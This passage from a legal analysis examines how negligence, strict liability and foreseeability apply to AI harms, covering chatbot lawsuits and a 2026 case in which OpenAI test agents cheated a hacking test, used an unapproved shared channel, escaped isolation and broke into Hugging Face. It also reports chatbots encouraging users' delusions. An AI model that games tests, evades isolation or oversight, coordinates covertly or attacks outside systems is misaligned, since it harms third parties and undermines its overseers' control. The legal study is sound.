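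Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts, such as fraud, if a person took them. A general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far, because users might then sue a company for retiring a model they had grown attached to.

The other gap concerns the cost of proving breach. Under what Ramakrishnan calls a behavioral malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff could get the case to a jury by showing that the model acted in a clearly flawed way, for instance by doing something that would be serious wrongdoing if a human did it. The jury could then find the developer careless without expert evidence about its testing. Courts already reason like this under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. A stronger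 version of the doctrine would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

This would make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove, but their lawyers would have less reason to look for internal documents that show carelessness. In the car industry, investigations by plaintiffs' lawyers have helped bring about recalls. Ramakrishnan accepts that this argument has force, but thinks it unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs so that the public can learn more. The prospect of punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct, should also keep lawyers looking for evidence of carelessness.

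Neither change affects proximate cause. Palsgraf had already persuaded a jury that the guards were careless, so making breach easier to prove would not have helped her. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's computers to learn its lowest price. The intrusion shuts down the supplier's refrigeration plant, gas escapes, and a neighbour is hurt. Because breaking in is a crime, the jury may infer that the agent's developer was careless. The neighbour still has to show that this kind of injury, to someone like her, was foreseeable.

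Ramakrishnan does discuss cause in fact, which requires a plaintiff to show that the developer's carelessness made a difference, for example that a skipped test would have revealed the fault. Weil argues that opaque models make this very hard to prove. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement, citing *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain type of accident, and that type of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. This helps to connect the skipped test to the break-in, but it doesn't solve the neighbour's problem.

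Ramakrishnan also warns that any form of liability discourages developers from investigating risks. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, the company creates evidence that it knew, which may expose it to punitive damages. The law can even reward a riskier release. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used, whereas a company that keeps the model on its own servers can log what users do. These incentives matter more for AI than for most products because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose a harm, but doubts that this would be enough and wants regulators to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024, before highly dangerous capabilities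 had emerged, Ramakrishnan had argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI.

### Liability without carelessness

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would apply strict liability to the development of the most advanced AI. The law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that carry large risks even when people are careful. Weil's first examples are dynamite and a pet tiger. If a neighbour's tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour must pay however carefully he kept it. Vladeck had already argued for strict liability in 2014. Abungu summarises the argument as being that strict liability guarantees compensation to victims and puts the cost of injuries on those who profit from AI.

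Weil mainly objects that negligence cannot deal with behaviour that science does not yet know how to predict or prevent. A plaintiff has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and for such behaviour there is none. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Courts have said the same about selling drugs too harmful for anyone to take, and Lord Reid, one of the judges in *Hughes*, once said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, nobody should play it there. This is a good answer when a model is so dangerous that no sensible company would release it, but it does not help someone hurt by a useful model that the developer was right to release.

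Foreseeability still matters under strict liability, though it plays a smaller role. Weil accepts that under the Restatement (Third) an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and he expects disagreement over whether advanced AI qualifies. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, an article by Renee Henson, argues that developers' ignorance of what their systems can do is a reason for strict liability. But ignorance alone does not satisfy the test, because a court must still find that the risk is highly significant.

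Strict liability also requires that the harm come from the danger that made the activity abnormal. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability because blasting is considered abnormally dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for its effect on mink. A distant victim of a strange AI accident would not have to prove carelessness under strict liability, but like Palsgraf, she might still lose because her harm was too far removed from the expected danger.

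### Who pays for the risk that remains

An invented example shows what strict liability would change. A developer rents out 100,000 warehouse agents. Without safeguards, each agent has a 3 in 10,000 chance per year of injuring someone, and an injury causes an average loss of $1 million, so the expected loss is $300 per agent per year. A safeguard costing $80 a year per agent would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to $100. A second safeguard, costing another $150 a year, would eliminate the remaining risk.

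A developer might have a choice of two safeguards, one that costs $80 and prevents $200 in injuries and one that costs $150 and prevents $100. Reasonable care requires only the first. Under negligence, a developer that buys it owes nothing for the injuries that still happen. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for those injuries but takes the same level of care, because paying $100 in claims is cheaper than spending $150 to prevent them.

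Strict liability may change the number of agents a developer deploys. Suppose it would cost the developer $100 a year per agent. The 20,000 least profitable agents each earn $60 a year after the cost of the safeguard, and all the others earn more than $100. The developer would lose $40 a year on each of those 20,000 agents, so it would withdraw them.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
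| Safeguard the developer buys | $80 | $80 |
| Agents in use | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Expected injuries per year | 10 | 8 |
| Who bears the remaining loss | Victims: $10 million | Developer: $8 million |

Withdrawing those agents prevents $2 million of injuries and gives up $1.2 million in profit, which looks like a net gain. The developer is $9.2 million worse off, but $8 million of that compensates victims for losses they would otherwise have borne. Strict liability also rewards research into cheaper safeguards. If research could bring the $150 safeguard down to $90, a strictly liable developer would save $10 per agent by using it. Under negligence, the discovery would raise the standard of care and cost the developer $90 per agent, so the developer has little reason to do the research. This partly answers Esper and Keating, since making someone pay for an injury that nobody can prevent today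 may help prevent it later.

Withdrawing the agents looks worse if other people benefit from them without paying. If each of the 20,000 agents were also worth $70 a year to outsiders, withdrawing them would destroy $2.6 million of value to prevent $2 million of injuries. This is Ramakrishnan's first objection to strict liability. A general-purpose model probably benefits outsiders in many ways, and liability would affect what it does as well as how many people use it. A developer that must pay whenever a user misuses information about medicine doses will make its model refuse too many honest questions. Weil would subsidise the beneficial uses. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop the model from refusing, and that no government is likely to manage a subsidy detailed enough to stop it.

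Ramakrishnan's second objection concerns losses too large for any company to pay. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company, because a jury could find that it had taken reasonable care.

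Weil's proposal on punitive damages addresses the same problem by making the developer pay earlier. In episode 28 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI risk, Weil argues that people should be able to sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Suppose one $10 trillion catastrophe is likely for every 100,000 small accidents of some kind. Nobody could collect $10 trillion afterwards, but a court could add $100 million to the damages for each small accident, so that the developer would pay for the whole risk while it still could. Courts now reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, so *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil 2024) argues for making them more widely available.

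The arithmetic works only if small accidents come first and somebody can estimate how often they would turn into catastrophes. This brings back the question of foreseeability, because the court has to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The best source for that estimate would usually be the developer's own research. This makes Ramakrishnan's third objection, about evidence, more serious, because a company that measured the risk would be helping to calculate the damages it owes.

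### What California and the European Union enacted

California made a much smaller change. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned in May 2025 that AI systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee, and that courts might struggle to apply foreseeability to them. The California Legislature's resulting law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and does not resolve that difficulty. It bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously, but it also lets defendants present "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" and evidence that someone else was at fault. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified that these arguments remained available.

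The law firm Baker Botts concludes that AB 316 removes only one argument and does not create strict liability. If a household agent sets fire to a kitchen, its developer can no longer argue that the agent, not the company, did it, but can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do such a thing. The two arguments are hard to separate when the behaviour was unexpected because the agent acts on its own, and AB 316 gives judges no test for telling them apart.

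The European Union went further with its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness, even if they neither bought nor used it. Much like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, the directive requires a court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

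The directive nevertheless keeps a defence for a manufacturer that proves no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, either at release or while the product was still under its control. This is harder to establish than an ordinary plea that the harm was unforeseeable, because the manufacturer bears the burden of proof and is held to the most advanced knowledge available, even if it knew less itself. A developer that keeps updating its model also has to keep up with new research. The factory in *Doughty* might have succeeded with this defence, since the danger was discovered only after the accident.

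For AI, the defence's success depends largely on what a court counts as the defect. The defence will almost always fail if the defect is a general tendency of agents to take unsafe steps, because that tendency is well known. It may often succeed if the defect is the particular flaw that made one agent light one stove. Member states may also withdraw the defence for certain categories of product where the public interest justifies it, so the same accident could lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

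## Suits by people who never used the AI system

American courts are facing these questions mainly in suits about chatbots. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than twenty suits pending in June 2026 against OpenAI alone, the maker of ChatGPT. Many concern harm to users. A user is easy to foresee because the developer built the product for people like him and may have a record of every message he sent. A stranger whom a user attacks, or whose computers an AI agent breaks into, is in a position more like Palsgraf's, because the stranger had no dealings with the developer and may never have heard of its product.

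### A user's death: Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him.

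On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Florida law seldom requires anyone to prevent a suicide unless they have taken custody of the person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that the defendants had not. Garcia argued that their control over the app was enough, but Conway found no authority for that. Conway relied instead on *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.*, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision. Under *McCain*, a duty arises when someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and they are in a position to control the risk. Conway held that Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew the app was dangerous were sufficient.

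The allegations were sufficient only for that stage of the case. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether anyone had been careless or had caused the death. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. No jury tested the allegations, because the parties settled in January 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026).

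The order may still help strangers, because *McCain* refers to a risk to "others" rather than to customers. Under *McCain*, the judge decides duty by asking only whether the defendant's conduct created a broad "zone of risk". Whether the particular injury was foreseeable is a question of proximate cause. This zone is much wider than Cardozo's, and a stranger can be inside it even if nobody had her in mind.

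Conway also treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than about ideas the characters expressed. Florida has let foreseeable bystanders bring strict liability claims over defective products since 1976. Conway cited a 2022 Florida case in which a person hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft sued the company, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. The trial court accepted that Lyft's app was a product, and the claim did not require the injured person to have used it.

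### A stranger's death: the Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded six other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. On 10 May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court. Claims Journal (2026) described the suit as at least the second in the United States to accuse OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting.

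Joshi alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about mass shootings and how lethal his weapons were, and asked when the student union was busiest. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her claim that OpenAI "should have realized" what these messages, taken together, would lead to. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that she also argues the company should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

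Joshi argues that OpenAI created a danger by releasing a chatbot that helped a man plan an attack. In OpenAI's account, the company is more like a bystander who failed to stop someone else's crime, and American law rarely requires bystanders to act. *McCain* applies to people who create risks, so whether OpenAI owed a duty may depend on which account the judge accepts. Conway's reasoning favours Joshi, but it does not bind another federal judge, and Sewell was a user, whereas Chabba was not.

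OpenAI's claim that it could not have known also recalls the parcel in *Palsgraf*. The guards could not see through the newspaper around the parcel and did not have to inspect it, but OpenAI could have had software or employees examine Ikner's messages. If the messages were as Joshi describes them, the dispute is partly about whether a developer has a duty to inspect conversations.

An invented example shows why OpenAI would resist such a duty. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot about guns or shootings in a year, and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others would produce about 100,000 reports, nearly all about innocent people. This is a good argument against reporting every alarming conversation to the police, but a weaker one against less burdensome precautions, such as making the chatbot stop answering when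 a user combines questions about weapons, killing and crowds.

### When somebody else commits the crime

Even if OpenAI was careless, it can argue that the gunman's crime was an intervening act that freed it from liability. Lazansky took a similar view of the man who carried fireworks into the station, though that man was only careless. Courts used to be especially reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a derailed tank car spilled gasoline and a man nearby struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable for the explosion if he struck the match innocently, but not if he meant to start a fire, because the railroad did not have to anticipate a crime.

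Courts make an exception when the defendant should have guarded against the crime. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a Virginia railroad carried a young woman past her station and left her to walk back through an area known to be dangerous, where two men raped her. The court held that the railroad could be liable because the risk of an attack made its conduct careless. The Restatement (Second) of Torts adopted the same principle.

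Joshi's case fits the exception if a reasonable developer would have limited what ChatGPT told potential attackers. Because such limits are meant to prevent violence, OpenAI could hardly use the violence as an excuse for not having them. But that still leaves the question of whether OpenAI was required to have them.

A lawsuit over an earlier school shooting shows how a court might answer no. A fourteen-year-old killed three girls at a Kentucky high school in 1997, and their parents sued companies whose video games, film and websites they blamed for influencing him. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeal court rejected the claims. It held that the killings were not foreseeable enough for the companies to owe the girls a duty of care, and that the ideas in games and films were not products for the purposes of strict liability. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT also supplied only words.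 Joshi can answer that the game makers sold the same game to everybody and never heard from the killer, while ChatGPT responded to one man's questions over several months. Her argument is persuasive if the messages revealed a plan, but much less so if each looked like an ordinary question.

### Victims whom the developer could identify

The best-known case on warning a potential victim is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her.

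In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, that may mean warning the intended victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Tatiana Tarasoff was a stranger to the psychologist, but his relationship with the patient was enough to create a duty to her.

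The same court limited the *Tarasoff* duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The court refused to require a warning because he had not threatened a particular child. A Florida appeal court went further in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) and declined to adopt the duty at all. Joshi would have difficulty relying on *Tarasoff* because her husband was one of many people on a campus and the shooting happened in Florida.

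In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California court that December. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's paranoid delusions for months and agreed with him that his mother was spying on him. If so, Adams could be identified from the conversations. But in the chats that were public when the estate sued, Soelberg did not say he planned to kill her, whereas Tarasoff's killer had announced his intention. The estate has a better argument if it treats the chatbot's agreement as the danger, because it then does not need to prove that OpenAI failed to pass on a threat.

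A suit by a woman using the name Jane Doe comes closest to *Tarasoff*. She alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her, and that she reported him to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If she proves this, OpenAI can't plausibly call her an unforeseeable plaintiff. It can still argue that its relationship with a user is nothing like that of a therapist, who examines the patient and is trained to judge danger. Doe's report weakens that argument, because nobody needed to diagnose the man to understand it.

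### Harm that began with the AI: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. KQED explains that OpenAI had told the agents to hack as part of the test, but not to attack another company. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, used a shared channel that OpenAI had not approved.

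California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face says the agents reached five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own work.

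OpenAI cannot use the argument about intervening crimes in its usual form, because no human criminal came between the company and the damage here. Under California's AB 316, it also cannot simply blame the agents. The remaining question is whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen the attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. But the state also alleges that OpenAI knows its models "do not behave predictably", as *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports. The two allegations are consistent if OpenAI could not predict which company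 its agents would attack, or how, but knew that agents trained to hack might attack somebody.

Lior and Rane make this argument about AI in general, but California's allegations are more specific. It alleges that during testing OpenAI removed safeguards that it includes in its public models, and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The alleged warning signs would be the better evidence in a negligence case, because they concern the same danger that led to the attack.

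OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This argument would hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because a reasonable developer would anticipate a problem that the whole industry knows about. It might help on breach, where a jury may compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors, although an entire industry can be careless.

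### What a state can claim and a victim cannot

California accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Unlike a plaintiff suing for negligence, Bonta does not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular victim, because an attorney general sues on behalf of the public.

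The remedies are different too. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property it obtained improperly, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. None of this would compensate someone an agent injured. California could win without the court deciding whether a distant victim of the same attack could recover damages.

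The state can also describe the danger very broadly, alleging that a future loss of control could threaten any product or service that depends on a computer system or the internet. This helps show a danger to the public, but a negligence plaintiff would do better to explain why people like her were at risk. Hugging Face could argue that it hosts the kind of material agents might want when they try to cheat on a test. Its customers could argue that anyone who broke into the platform might reach their data. A business that relied on one of those customers would have a weaker claim.

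Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, raises the duty of care, but EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes that duty as owed to Florida consumers, a group that does not obviously include people whom a consumer or an agent attacks.

Even a foreseeable victim may recover nothing in negligence if she loses only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers after a months-long leak from an underground storage site forced thousands of residents to move out. The losses were easy to foresee, but the Supreme Court of California rejected the businesses' negligence claims because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage. The judges feared that they would have no sensible way to limit such claims. If a restaurant could recover for missing customers, its suppliers could ask to recover for missing orders, and so could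 the suppliers' own suppliers.

If an agent enters a company's computers and the company loses only staff time and business, it may face the same obstacle. It can try to show that the agent damaged its property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. A patient injured because an agent shut down a hospital's equipment would not face this obstacle, but she would still have to prove the rest of her claim. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty for agents that commit acts that would be crimes if a person did them would help the company more than the patient.

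### Whether earlier incidents make later ones foreseeable

Courts have long asked how much warning a defendant needs before it must guard against a harm, particularly in suits against landlords over crimes on their property. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), a woman raped in the shop where she worked argued that the shopping centre should have hired guards. The Supreme Court of California rejected her claim, reasoning that a landlord must take a costly precaution only if the crime is highly foreseeable, and that a plaintiff can rarely show this without evidence of similar crimes on the property.

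AI developers now have many such warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. A developer that runs a hacking test with a poorly secured internet connection after July 2026 can hardly call an escape unforeseeable. Better isolation may also cost much less, relative to the danger, than guarding a shopping centre all day. But the incidents do not make every kind of AI accident foreseeable. Knowing that agents have escaped from a test to cheat does little to help a developer predict whether a household agent will light a stove at night.

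The date of each incident also matters. According to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, the two states' attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter in September 2025 that they were concerned about a murder-suicide in Connecticut, apparently the Adams case. Someone whom a deluded user attacks after that letter can use it as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. Joshi cannot, because her husband died five months earlier, in April 2025. She has to rely on what OpenAI knew by then and on Ikner's own messages.

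Developers may conclude that disclosing less makes them safer. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 incidents. Secrecy gives limited protection to the company that had the incident, because a plaintiff can demand its internal records and use them to show what it knew. It may protect other developers more, because a competitor that never heard of the incident can argue that no reasonable company in its position would have expected one like it. A person injured by the competitor's agent may then lose her case because another company kept its incident secret.
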